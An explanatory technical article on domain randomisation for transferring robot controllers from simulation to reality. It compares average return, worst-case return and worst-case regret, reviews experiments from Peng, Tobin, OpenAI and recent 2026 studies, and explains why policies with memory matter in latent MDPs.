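# Domain randomisation: transfer from simulation and worst-case regret

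## What domain randomisation is and how its failures are measured

Domain randomisation is a method for training a robot's controller in simulation so that it also works in the real world. The controller practises in many copies of the simulator that differ at random in properties such as friction, mass and lighting, rather than in one with fixed settings. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, an early paper on the method, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) suggested that if the simulator varies enough, the real world may look to the trained model like one more variation.

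Whether domain randomisation has worked in a given case depends on the measure of success. The definitions matter because a different controller can be best under each of three reasonable measures.

### Policies, episodes and environments

A simulator is a program that takes the position of, say, a robot arm and the commands to its motors, and computes where the arm will be a fraction of a second later. The arm's controller is a *policy*, a rule (nowadays usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into an action. Training proceeds in *episodes*, each a single attempt at the task. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to push a puck to a target on a table, using simulated episodes of 100 steps, or about four seconds. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon*, H.

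Each step yields a *reward*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its expected return. Peng and colleagues set the reward to 0 when the puck was near its target and −1 otherwise. If episodes have a fixed length H, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so we can let rewards range from 0 to 1. The return then lies between 0 and H, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most H.

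The standard mathematical model here is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. Changing the friction changes the probabilities, so every setting of the simulator's parameters gives a different MDP. An *environment*, from here on, is one such setting, or the real world itself; other authors write "task", "level" or "domain". The environments that occur in training make up the *family*, and M is their number when it is finite. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its simulator in just this way, as a family of MDPs together with a distribution that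 supplies one member per episode. (Theorists speak of a latent MDP when the agent does not know which member it has got.)

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) separates visual parameters, such as lighting and textures, from dynamics parameters, such as masses, joint friction and contact forces. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends this scheme from robots to software agents that call external tools, with noisy text in place of sensor noise and temporary API errors in place of unreliable motors.

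### Why a policy fails outside its simulator

Every simulator simplifies reality, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list many of the ways in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, while a real motor lags. Simulators also rarely model the drop in battery voltage under load, which can leave a real robot short of torque during a fast acceleration. They replace the complicated physics of contact with point contacts or springs, which can produce forces that do not exist in nature. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts such mismatches by whether they affect observations, actions, transitions or rewards.

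A small simulation error can do disproportionate harm because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the return. If a spurious contact force holds an object in place in simulation, the policy earns as much reward as it would for a real grip. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting inaccuracies and odd corner cases, and can then be dangerous on a real machine. Peng and colleagues sent identical target movements to a simulated arm and a real one and recorded clearly different motions. A network they had trained at a single parameter setting failed all ten of its trials on the real arm.

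Engineers can reduce the mismatch between a simulator and the real system by measuring the system and tuning the simulator until the two agree, which is called system identification. Tobin and colleagues describe this as slow and error-prone, and it leaves out effects the simulator cannot represent, such as wear or play in the gears. Domain randomisation trains across many plausible simulator settings instead of searching for one correct setting. In practice engineers do both, first calibrating the simulator roughly so that the random variation around it has a fair chance of covering the real system.

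### The procedure

1. Draw a value for each parameter from its range.
2. Run an episode with those values, without showing them to the policy.
3. Update the policy so as to raise its return.
4. Go back to step 1, and continue until the policy stops improving.
5. Put the policy on the real system without further training.

For the puck task, Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters. Most, such as masses and friction, stayed fixed for a whole episode, while the delay between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or about eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), a project on balancing a pole on a moving cart, uses the term "zero-shot transfer" for applying a simulator-trained controller directly to hardware without fine-tuning.

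Step 1 is limited because, as *World Models* (2026) points out, the procedure varies parameters within one physics engine without changing the engine's assumptions. For example, if the engine treats all bodies as rigid, no choice of friction or mass will make one bend.

### Return, regret and the sim-to-real gap

Write $V_e(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, and $V_e^*$ for the highest expected return that any policy could reach there, including a policy built for $e$ and nothing else. Let $\nu$ be the distribution from which training draws environments. The *average return* is

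$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\nu}\big[V_e(\pi)\big],$$

which for M equally likely environments is the plain mean of M numbers. Domain randomisation maximises this quantity, the *average objective*. The *worst-case return* is the policy's lowest return over the family:

$$\min_{e} V_e(\pi).$$

*Regret* compares the policy with what was achievable in the same environment, and *worst-case regret* is its largest value over the family:

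$$\mathrm{Regret}_e(\pi)=V_e^*-V_e(\pi),\qquad \max_{e}\,\mathrm{Regret}_e(\pi).$$

If $e^*$ stands for the real environment, the *sim-to-real gap* of a simulator-trained policy is its regret there:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V_{e^*}^*-V_{e^*}(\pi).$$

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) give this last definition in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They assume that the real environment is a member of the family, so the sim-to-real gap cannot exceed the worst-case regret. An engineer can therefore use worst-case regret as an upper bound on the gap without knowing which member the robot will meet. If the real environment is outside the family, the gap may exceed that bound.

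Terminology varies between papers. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses "sim-to-real gap" for the mismatch between simulator and world, which causes the loss in return, rather than for the size of that loss. Aljalbout and colleagues call the mismatch the "reality gap", and they define a "performance gap" as the absolute difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality, which also differs from regret. A small performance gap is good evidence that the simulator predicted the policy's return, but not that the return was high. A robot that never moves might have zero return both in simulation and in reality, which would give it a performance gap of zero and the largest possible regret.

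### Three policies, three winners

Suppose a robot must walk on a dry, wet or icy floor, each equally likely, in episodes of 100 steps. On ice, even a policy designed for ice makes almost no progress.

| | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100 | 60 | 10 | | | |
| Policy X | 95 | 55 | 2 | 50.7 | 2 | **8** |
| Policy Y | 100 | 30 | 10 | 46.7 | **10** | 30 |
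| Policy Z | 100 | 58 | 0 | **52.7** | 0 | 10 |

Z has the highest average return. It beats X by 5 points on the dry floor and 3 on the wet one, and loses to X by only 2 on ice, where it fails completely. Y has the best worst-case return because it earns the full 10 points on ice. It earns only 30 on the wet floor, half of what was available, but this doesn't affect its worst-case return because 30 is still more than 10. X has the smallest worst-case regret because it is never more than 8 points short of what was possible, even though it is not the best of the three on any floor.

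Ranking policies by mean regret gives the same order as ranking them by average return. The mean of the best possible returns is 56.7 for every policy, so the mean regrets of X, Y and Z (6, 10 and 4) put them in the same order as their average returns. The order differs only when policies are ranked by their largest regret instead of the mean.

The subtraction does matter when worst-case regret is compared with worst-case return. Returns here cannot fall below zero, so a policy's regret in an environment cannot exceed the best return available there, which on ice is 10. If a fourth environment is added in which the battery is dead and no policy can earn anything, all three policies have a return of 0 and a regret of 0 there. Their worst-case regrets stay at 8, 30 and 10, but their worst-case returns all become 0, so worst-case return no longer distinguishes them. *Emergent Complexity and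 Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakness in training, where a program that chooses environments to minimise return is rewarded for producing mazes whose goal is unreachable.

Penalties complicate this. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that must decide whether to look for a bowl in one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, and a failed attempt loses points. A policy that protects its worst-case return has reason not to try, even if nobody in real use would put the bowl in the locked cabinet. The penalty also affects regret. The best policy for the locked cabinet is to leave it alone, so a policy that tries has a regret equal to the penalty. An environment where success is impossible drops out of the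 regret calculation only if every policy does equally badly in it.

These measures predate robot learning. Dennis and colleagues match the average over equally weighted environments to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case return to Wald's maximin principle, and worst-case regret to Savage's minimax regret rule. Minimax regret has since become a training rule as well. Lanier and colleagues consider the average acceptable where good average results in training are known to carry over to use. They think it can be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in environments that carry little weight in the average.

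### The other meaning of "regret"

So far regret has been the shortfall of a finished policy in one environment. Much of reinforcement learning theory uses the word for a different quantity, the total reward that a learner misses while it is still learning. If $\rho^*$ is the best achievable average reward per step and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the accumulated loss after $T$ steps is

$$L(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

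The loss accumulated during training and the regret of the final policy can differ enormously. A training algorithm may perform badly over a million simulated episodes and still produce an excellent policy, so that the accumulated loss is huge but the policy's regret is small. In domain randomisation, the failures during training happen in simulation, where they use computing time but damage nothing. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) makes this distinction when it discusses earlier theoretical work, whose guarantees cover the final policy but not the losses during training.

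A finished policy's regret and a learner's accumulated loss coincide in a policy with memory, also called a *history-dependent policy*, whose action may depend on everything it has observed so far in the episode. Such a policy can learn during an episode even though its network weights no longer change after training. Suppose the best policy for a certain floor earns 1 at each of 100 steps. A policy with memory starts without information about the floor, takes eight steps to identify how slippery it is, earns nothing during those steps, and then matches the best policy. Its return is 92, so its regret as a finished policy and its accumulated loss as a learner are both 8.

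Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built policies of this kind. In one experiment they trained a network with memory on randomly generated sets of slot machines, each with its own unknown payout probability, and then tested it on new sets. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network collected an average of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a classical rule that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins approximation 463.7. The network therefore did learn within an episode, though not always as well as the best available method. Duan and colleagues also note that maximising the expected total reward over such a run is equivalent to minimising the accumulated loss in expected rewards, which is the same point about averages as in the walking robot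 example.

Chen and colleagues turned the connection into an inequality. Let the *diameter* D be the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. They show that the best return in an episode of H steps is at most $H\rho^*+D$, where the D allows for the difference between an episode that stops and a process that runs for ever. Subtracting the policy's own expected return from both sides gives

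$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le L(H)+D.$$

A fixed policy with memory can carry out a learning algorithm, so any proof that the algorithm loses little over H steps also proves that the policy has small regret in the real environment.

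## Choosing what to randomise, and how well the policies transfer

Worst-case regret bounds the sim-to-real gap only if the real system belongs to the family. An engineer has to build that family by hand, deciding which simulator parameters vary, how far and how often. A few recent experiments isolate one of these decisions at a time, but much of the practice is still trial and error.

### Calibrating the simulator

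Calibration comes before randomisation because it sets the centre of the ranges. Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, trained a two-armed robot on wheels to do kitchen tasks entirely in simulation. They first sent movement commands to the real arms and replayed them in thousands of simulated copies of the robot, each with different physical parameters. They kept the copy whose gripper positions, gripper angles and joint angles came closest to the real ones, then compared simulation and reality on ten other movements. The simulated gripper was on average 83.4 mm away from the real one with default parameters, and 13.3 mm away after calibration. The largest error in each movement, averaged over the ten movements, fell from 120.7 mm to 40.6 mm. A gripper that is four centimetres off can miss a drawer handle, so randomisation still had to cover the remaining error.

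Sometimes calibration is enough without randomisation. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) built one controller to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and another to keep it balanced. They trained the balancing controller on a single accurate model, without randomisation. It worked on the real cart, and recovered when they tapped the pole as far as 14 degrees from upright. The first swing-up controller, which they trained in much the same way, broke the cart's plastic wheel in about two seconds. It had switched the motor from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within a fiftieth of a second, which had no consequence in the simulator. Xu and Tran then added a filter to smooth the commands and began to randomise.

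### Visual, spatial and dynamics parameters

Designers can also randomise spatial parameters, such as table height and camera position, in addition to the visual and dynamics parameters of the previous section. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, tested how much each kind contributes. They used a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The model learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations per task instead of by trial and error, so randomisation here means varying the scenes in which the simulator produces the demonstrations.

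They repeated the training with different parameters randomised and tested each version on a real two-armed robot in 1,560 trials over five tasks, varying the tablecloth, lighting, objects, clutter and placement. The table gives the success rates from these trials. The first column of figures is the unweighted mean of the five task rates, and the other two give the rates for the tasks with the lowest and highest success.

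| Randomised in training | Mean of five tasks | Hitting a block with a hammer | Stacking two bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 8.4% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 4.6% | 31.5% |
| Background textures | 15.4% | 2.7% | 40.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% | 4.6% | 42.3% |
| Table height | 26.6% | 6.5% | 49.6% |
| All five | 37.8% | 11.5% | 63.1% |

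Randomising the spatial parameters helped most, even though they varied very little. The table moved up or down by at most 3 cm and the camera by at most 1 cm, while the background textures came from a library of 11,000. Jin and colleagues think that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. It may also help because a real table and camera are never exactly where the simulator puts them, and an error of a centimetre is enough to miss a small bell. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the ranking of the parameters might change with other ranges.

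The parameter that most reduces real-world success need not be the one that helps most when randomised in training. Clutter lowered real-world success more than any other test condition, but randomising clutter alone barely improved on no randomisation.

Jin and colleagues also varied the realism of the simulator. Better rendering improved real-world success up to a medium setting and only marginally after that. Training with very unrealistic physics (almost no friction, and gravity of 0.05 m/s² instead of 9.81) did less harm than crude rendering. That result probably depends on the tasks, because lifting a bottle along a demonstrated path requires little knowledge of friction, whereas the path of a pushed puck depends on friction. Peng and colleagues retrained their puck-pushing policy with one parameter at a time held fixed, and performance dropped especially sharply when they fixed the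 control delay or removed the sensor noise.

### Ranges and distributions

Baik and Lee publish the whole list of what they randomised. These are some of the entries:

| Parameter | How the simulator draws it |
|---|---|
| Camera position | Normal noise, standard deviation 3 cm |
| Camera angle | Uniform between −5° and 5° |
| Cabinet height | Normal, mean 85 cm, standard deviation 3 cm |
| Object mass | Uniform between 0.1 and 0.5 kg |
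| Static friction of objects | Uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Gains of the robot's joint controllers | Base value times a normal factor, mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Light intensity | 3,000 × 2^u, with u uniform between −1.5 and 1.5 |
| Mug shape | One of 80 models |
| Robot's starting place | Anywhere in the room without a collision |

The controller gains vary by about 10%, because they belong to one robot, which Baik and Lee could measure. The objects may be anything a kitchen contains, so their mass varies by a factor of five. The shape of the distribution matters too. With a uniform distribution, the policy never trains on values outside the range. A normal distribution has no fixed limits, but it rarely produces extreme values, so they carry little weight in the average objective. The formula for light makes halving the brightness as likely as doubling it, which suits a quantity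 that varies multiplicatively.

Baik and Lee did not test the entries one by one, so their results don't tell us which of them the robot needed.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, used a simulated pendulum to study what happens when a randomisation range is wrong. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real system. An imaginary engineer guesses that the pendulum's mass and length are both 1, but the true values are 2 and 1.5. The engineer can use a limited number of test runs to measure the hidden system, and can also choose how widely to randomise around the resulting estimate. Returns are negative here, so a figure closer to zero is better.

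| Training environments | Test runs used for measuring | Do they include the true system? | Mean return on the hidden system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guess alone | 0 | No | −771 |
| The guess ±50% | 0 | No, mass stops at 1.5 | −764 |
| Everything from 0.3 to 3.0 | 0 | Yes | −749 |
| The estimate alone | 10 | Only approximately | −344 |
| The estimate alone | 50 | Only approximately | −337 |

The ±50% range is too narrow to include the true mass, and the policy trained on it does no better than one trained on the wrong guess alone. The widest range includes the true mass, but the return hardly changes. Another policy earns −337 on the hidden system, so the best possible return is at least that, and the regret of the widest-range policy is at least 412. Rizvi and Tomar say that even their best policies fall short of optimal control, so the true regret is larger.

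They attribute the poor result to a single policy having to compromise across the whole range, which makes it mediocre on each pendulum. They also mention two other possible causes. The extremes of the range include pendulums that the motor can barely control, and 75,000 training steps may be too few for a harder problem. Whatever the cause, including the real system in the training range did not ensure good transfer. Transfer can also succeed without including it. A policy trained only on the estimated pendulum transferred well, even though after 50 test runs the estimate was still 0.64 away from the true parameters, compared with 1.12 for the original guess.

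Once there was any measurement, extra variation only lowered return. A band of ±20% around the estimate lowered it by 18 to 35 points, and a band of ±50% by 165 to 198. This setup favoured measurement, though, because only two parameters were unknown and the simulator could represent the hidden system exactly. A real robot also has faults that no value of mass or length can reproduce, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to help more there. Even in their setup, a wide range helped when there were no measurements and the first guess was much further off. Their figures are means over ten training runs on one hidden system at a time, so they don't measure the worst case over a family of systems.

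Xu and Tran had a similar result on real hardware. They calculated how strongly each parameter affects the motion of the cart and pole, chose three motor parameters with low to moderate influence, and varied these by ±5%. The resulting swing-up controller was the only one that worked on the real cart. Controllers trained with either four parameters or all physical parameters varied by ±10% failed. More randomisation gave a worse controller in this case, but it's hard to say why, because the number of parameters and the width of the ranges changed together, and Xu and Tran describe their tests as limited.

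### A new draw for each episode or each frame

In Peng and colleagues' puck simulator, delay and sensor noise changed within an episode but mass did not, as in reality. This also suits a policy with memory, which can work out whatever stays constant.

Jin and colleagues found that redrawing the background, lighting or camera position at every frame can work better than drawing it once per episode, although it is less realistic. They changed table height and clutter only between episodes, because a table that moved during a reach would spoil the demonstration. Redrawing at every frame raised mean real-world success by 5.9 percentage points for camera position, 5.6 for background and 0.8 for lighting. The largest single gain was on placing a cup on a coaster, where success rose from 10.2% to 23.1% when the background changed at every frame.

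Their explanation is that constant change keeps the policy from relying on a particular scene. Some of the effect may come simply from the larger number of backgrounds. With 100 demonstrations and one draw per episode, the policy sees at most 100 backgrounds per task. The bell-ringing task takes 85 steps on average, so a draw at every frame gives up to 8,500. More episodes might have had the same effect. This policy also chooses its movements from the current image alone, so it had no use for a scene that stays constant. The result may not hold for policies with memory.

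### Widening the ranges during training

A wide family may be learnable eventually but too hard at the start. Training can then begin with narrow ranges and widen them, which is called curriculum learning. Xu and Tran used the simplest version, widening the ranges from zero to full width at a constant rate over the first 100 or 500 episodes. With four parameters at ±10%, the controller trained on the gradual schedule swung the pole up in all 100 undisturbed simulated tests, while the one trained on the full ranges from the start never did.

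The average return would have picked the wrong one. The controller that never swung the pole up averaged −915, and the one that always did averaged −1,329. Xu and Tran conclude that expected reward alone is not a sufficient basis for choosing a controller. (Neither of the two worked on the real cart.)

A fixed schedule widens the ranges whether or not the policy is coping. OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced it with *automatic domain randomisation*, which ties the width of each range to the policy's performance:

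1. Start every parameter at a single value, so that the family has one member.
2. In some of the episodes, set one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range and draw the others as usual.
3. Once there are enough episodes for that end, take their average performance.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
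5. Repeat for all parameters and both ends until training stops.

Suppose friction currently ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the step is 0.05. If the policy does well in the episodes at 0.6, the upper end rises to 0.65. If it does badly in the episodes at 0.4, the lower end rises to 0.45. The two ends move independently. The engineer doesn't have to guess the final width, but still has to choose the parameters, the thresholds and the step.

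This procedure tests the edges of the family, but it can miss the worst case. Step 3 averages performance over random draws of all the other parameters, so a bad combination of two parameters can go unnoticed. The procedure also measures performance rather than regret, so it does not distinguish between two reasons a range stops growing: the task has become physically impossible, or it is possible but the policy hasn't learned it.

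*Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) reports that policies trained with fixed randomisation ranges tend to do worse in the target environment than policies trained with adaptive ones.

### The founding experiments, 2016 to 2019

The method became established in robotics with *CAD²RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016), which trained a neural network to steer a small quadrotor through indoor corridors using a single colour camera. According to Díez and Aznar, the network estimated the probability of a collision from the raw image, and the robot chose its velocity accordingly. All the training images came from a simulator that was not designed to look realistic. The lighting and the look of the surfaces varied so heavily that appearance was a poor guide to where the walls were, so the network had to rely on geometry.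 The quadrotor then flew in real corridors without any training on real images. Sadeghi and Levine measured its real-world performance by how often it collided, which is an average over flights.

Tobin and colleagues used the idea for robot arms a year later. Their network estimated the position of an object on a table from one camera image, and ordinary planning software used the estimate to move the arm. The simulated scenes had random colours, gradients and chequered patterns on every surface, along with random lights, camera positions and extra objects. On real images the average error was about 1.5 cm, and a real arm using these estimates picked the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. Like the earlier results, these figures are averages. Accuracy dropped noticeably when they trained with fewer than about 1,000 different textures.

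Peng and colleagues randomised dynamics instead of appearance, and used much wider ranges than most of those above. For example, the mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its normal value. A network without memory, trained with randomisation, succeeded in 67% of 12 real trials, while the one trained at a single setting had always failed. Their best policy, which had memory, succeeded in 89% of 28 real trials, close to its 91% in simulation. All these success rates are averages over trials on one arm.

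*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) applied domain randomisation to a machine that was harder to control, a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* lists object sizes, masses and friction among the properties that the simulator randomised. With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three years to reach similar performance in a simulator without it. In ten trials on the real hand, the policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 targets, compared with a median of 0 for the policy trained without it.

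OpenAI reported the result of every trial. The best of the ten reached all 50 targets and the worst reached one. All ten used the same hand and the same kind of block, so this spread comes from chance within one environment. We can't use it to judge how results vary across the family of environments, which is what a worst case means here.

The Rubik's cube project of 2019 used the same kind of hand, with automatic domain randomisation instead of hand-set ranges. A standard solving program chose the moves, and the policy had to carry them out with the fingers. The best policy, trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, completed the cube in 60% of trials when the scramble took 15 face turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest possible case. These rates come from only ten trials. A policy trained with hand-set ranges never completed the cube, and on average managed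 fewer than two steps of the solution before failing. These results are again averages, but splitting them by difficulty shows how much the success rate falls on the hardest scrambles.

### Average and worst results in recent work

Recent studies report averages as their headline figures, but they cover enough conditions for a reader to look for the worst one. Baik and Lee measured task progress, the share of a task's stages that the robot completes, over 10 or 20 trials per task in each setting. They compared their simulation-trained policy with π0.5, a general robot model that they fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task. They recorded those demonstrations in a mock kitchen that was also one of the test sites.

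The fine-tuned model did better in that kitchen, averaging 67.8% progress against the simulation-trained policy's 54.4%. It fell to 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home, while the simulation-trained policy stayed close to 57% in both. On their respective worst combinations of task and setting, the fine-tuned model made 18% progress and the simulation-trained policy made 40%. These minimums are rough because each combination had so few trials, but the difference is large. The simulation-trained policy has a regret of at least 13 percentage points in the mock kitchen, because the fine-tuned model did that much better there. Its regret in the pantry is unknown, since nobody trained a specialist for the pantry.

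Average progress also overstates the robot's reliability, since the simulation-trained policy finished 38 of 100 attempts in the unaltered mock kitchen. It is unclear how much of the policy's performance comes from randomisation, because Baik and Lee also pre-trained it on questions about simulated scenes and had it practise on its own simulated attempts.

Jin and colleagues publish results for each combination of task and test condition. With all five factors randomised, mean success was 37.8%, but the hammer task with clutter on the table had 0 successes in 60 trials. It also had 0 in 60 under every other training setting in that comparison, so no choice of what to randomise made a visible difference. Zero in 60 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. The robot succeeded at the hammer task in 3 of 20 trials on a clear table, so the task itself was possible, but we can't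 calculate the regret with clutter because nobody trained a policy specifically for that condition to find out what was achievable.

Changing the training algorithm helped about as much as changing what was randomised. Jin and colleagues took a model trained on unrandomised demonstrations, which had a mean success rate of 5.6% on the real robot, and trained it further by reinforcement learning in an unrandomised simulator. Its success rate rose to 33.4%, not far below the 37.8% from imitation with everything randomised. Reinforcement learning with randomisation reached 42.8%. All figures are averages over tasks and conditions.

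*AgentRobustBench* applies the same method to language models that call software tools. The benchmark disturbs 199 ordinary tasks in 22 ways, such as typing errors in the request, a second tool with the same name, misleading tool descriptions, and temporary errors when a tool runs. This produces 3,522 disturbed tasks. The experiment compares two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that differ only in their training examples. One version trained on about 4,000 clean examples, and the other on about 4,000 examples covering 16 of the 22 disturbances, all except the six kinds of runtime error.

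Average accuracy on the disturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same, at 63.8% and 64.3%. Subtracting the published losses from the clean accuracy gives the result for each group of disturbances:

| Disturbance | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of requests and descriptions | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Duplicate or redundant tools | 49.5% | 49.6% |
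| Misleading tool names and descriptions | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors (absent from both training sets) | 32.3% | 41.2% |

The worst group improved most, so the average and the worst group both improved in this case. The training did not guarantee this, and performance with duplicate tools did not improve even though they were among the training disturbances. Each group's figure is itself an average, and variants that abbreviated the correct tool's name were the hardest in the worst group, so the result for the worst single disturbance is below 31.2%.

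The improvement on runtime errors is surprising because those environments were outside the training family. The model probably improved because it became more persistent. With clean training it failed 808 of these tasks, and in 380 of them it gave up without calling a tool again. With randomised training it failed 702 and gave up in about 240. Failures from wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the extra attempts ended in wrong calls.

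## What the training optimises, and why the policy needs memory

However an engineer picks the family, the training maximises the average objective. If environment $m$ comes up with probability $w_m$, the problem written out in full is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbb{E}_m^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_m^{\pi}$ is the expectation when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $m$. The formula leaves open which policies compete for the maximum, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A policy that sees only the current state can do far worse than one that also remembers earlier steps.

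### Domain randomisation as a latent MDP

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) studied the same maximisation in *RL for Latent MDPs*. A latent MDP is a set of M MDPs that share their states and actions. In each episode, the agent acts for all H steps in one MDP, drawn at random at the start, without knowing which. Domain randomisation likewise draws simulator settings for each episode and hides them from the policy, so Chen and colleagues model it as the search for the best policy of a latent MDP in which all environments are equally likely.

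In an ordinary MDP, the current state contains everything that matters for the future, so some optimal policy depends only on the state and the number of steps left. In a latent MDP, the future also depends on which environment the agent is in. The agent can't see this, but earlier steps provide information about it. For instance, if a puck slides further than expected after a push, the friction is probably low.

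An agent that knows the M possible environments can summarise its whole history as M probabilities, one for each. Write $b_t(m)$ for the probability, at step $t$, that the environment is $m$. After the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and observes the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,P_m(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\,P_k(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

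Suppose a robot slips on 10% of its steps on a dry floor and 50% of its steps on ice, and both floors are equally likely. After one slip, the probability of ice is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. After two slips in a row, it is 96%.

The best policy for a latent MDP chooses its action from the state, these probabilities and the number of steps left. An action can be worth taking for its reward or for what it reveals about the environment. Information is most useful early in the episode, when many steps remain to use it, and useless at the last step. Maximising the average can therefore produce a policy that first identifies its environment and then exploits it, without anyone programming it to explore.

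### Two environments, two actions

As an example, suppose an episode has 100 steps, one state and two actions. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and action *b* does the reverse. The two environments are equally likely. The best possible return is 100 in each.

| Policy | Return in the first | Return in the second | Average return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
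| Always *a* | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| A fair coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| *a* once, then *b* for good if it paid nothing | 100 | 99 | 99.5 | 1 |

No memoryless policy has a lower worst-case regret than the coin. A memoryless policy that chooses *a* with probability $p_t$ at step $t$ earns $\sum p_t$ in the first environment and $100-\sum p_t$ in the second, so its two regrets add up to 100 and at least one is 50 or more. Every memoryless policy has an average return of exactly 50, so the coin scores no better on the average objective than a policy that fails completely in one environment.

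A policy with memory can tell the environments apart after one step. The policy in the last row has regret 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. No policy has a higher average return, because the first choice is a guess with an average reward of 0.5, and the reward for each of the other 99 steps is at most 1.

The advantage of memory grows with the number of environments. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments and ten actions, each of which earns points in a different one of them. Every memoryless policy then averages 10 points and has regret of at least 90 in at least one environment. A policy that tries the actions in turn until one earns points, then repeats it, averages 95.5, and its regret is never more than 9.

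Kwon and colleagues note that, with M environments, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the average return of the best policy with memory. Consider the environment with the highest achievable return, and suppose the policy built for it is used everywhere. It earns that return in one environment and, since rewards aren't negative, at least zero in the others, so its average is at least 1/M of the highest return. No policy can average more than the highest return. The examples above come close to this limit on what memory can add. The limit applies only to the average and puts no useful cap on regret in a single environment.

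A policy with memory also needs to observe something that differs between environments. In the example, it observes its rewards. In Chen and colleagues' model, it observes only states and its own actions, and the reward function is the same everywhere, so it has to identify the environment from how the state changes in response to its actions. A robot usually has to do the same, because the program that computes its reward in training is often missing on the real machine.

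### Memory without identification

Memory can be essential even to a controller that never works out which environment it is in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single number $x_t$ that the controller should keep near zero by adding a correction $u_t$ at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{ or }\ a=-1.1.$$

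Without a correction, $x$ grows by 10% per step, and in the second environment it also changes sign. A memoryless linear controller sets $u_t=k\,x_t$, which multiplies $x$ by $a+k$ at each step, so $x$ shrinks only if $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. This means $k$ must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first environment and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second, so no $k$ works for both.

The rule $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses only the previous value, stabilises both environments. The previous value usually has the same sign as the current one if $a$ is positive and the opposite sign if $a$ is negative, so the correction opposes the growth in either case. If $x$ starts at 10 with no previous value, the values in the first environment are 10, 11, 10, 8.7 and 7.5, and those in the second have the same sizes with alternating signs.

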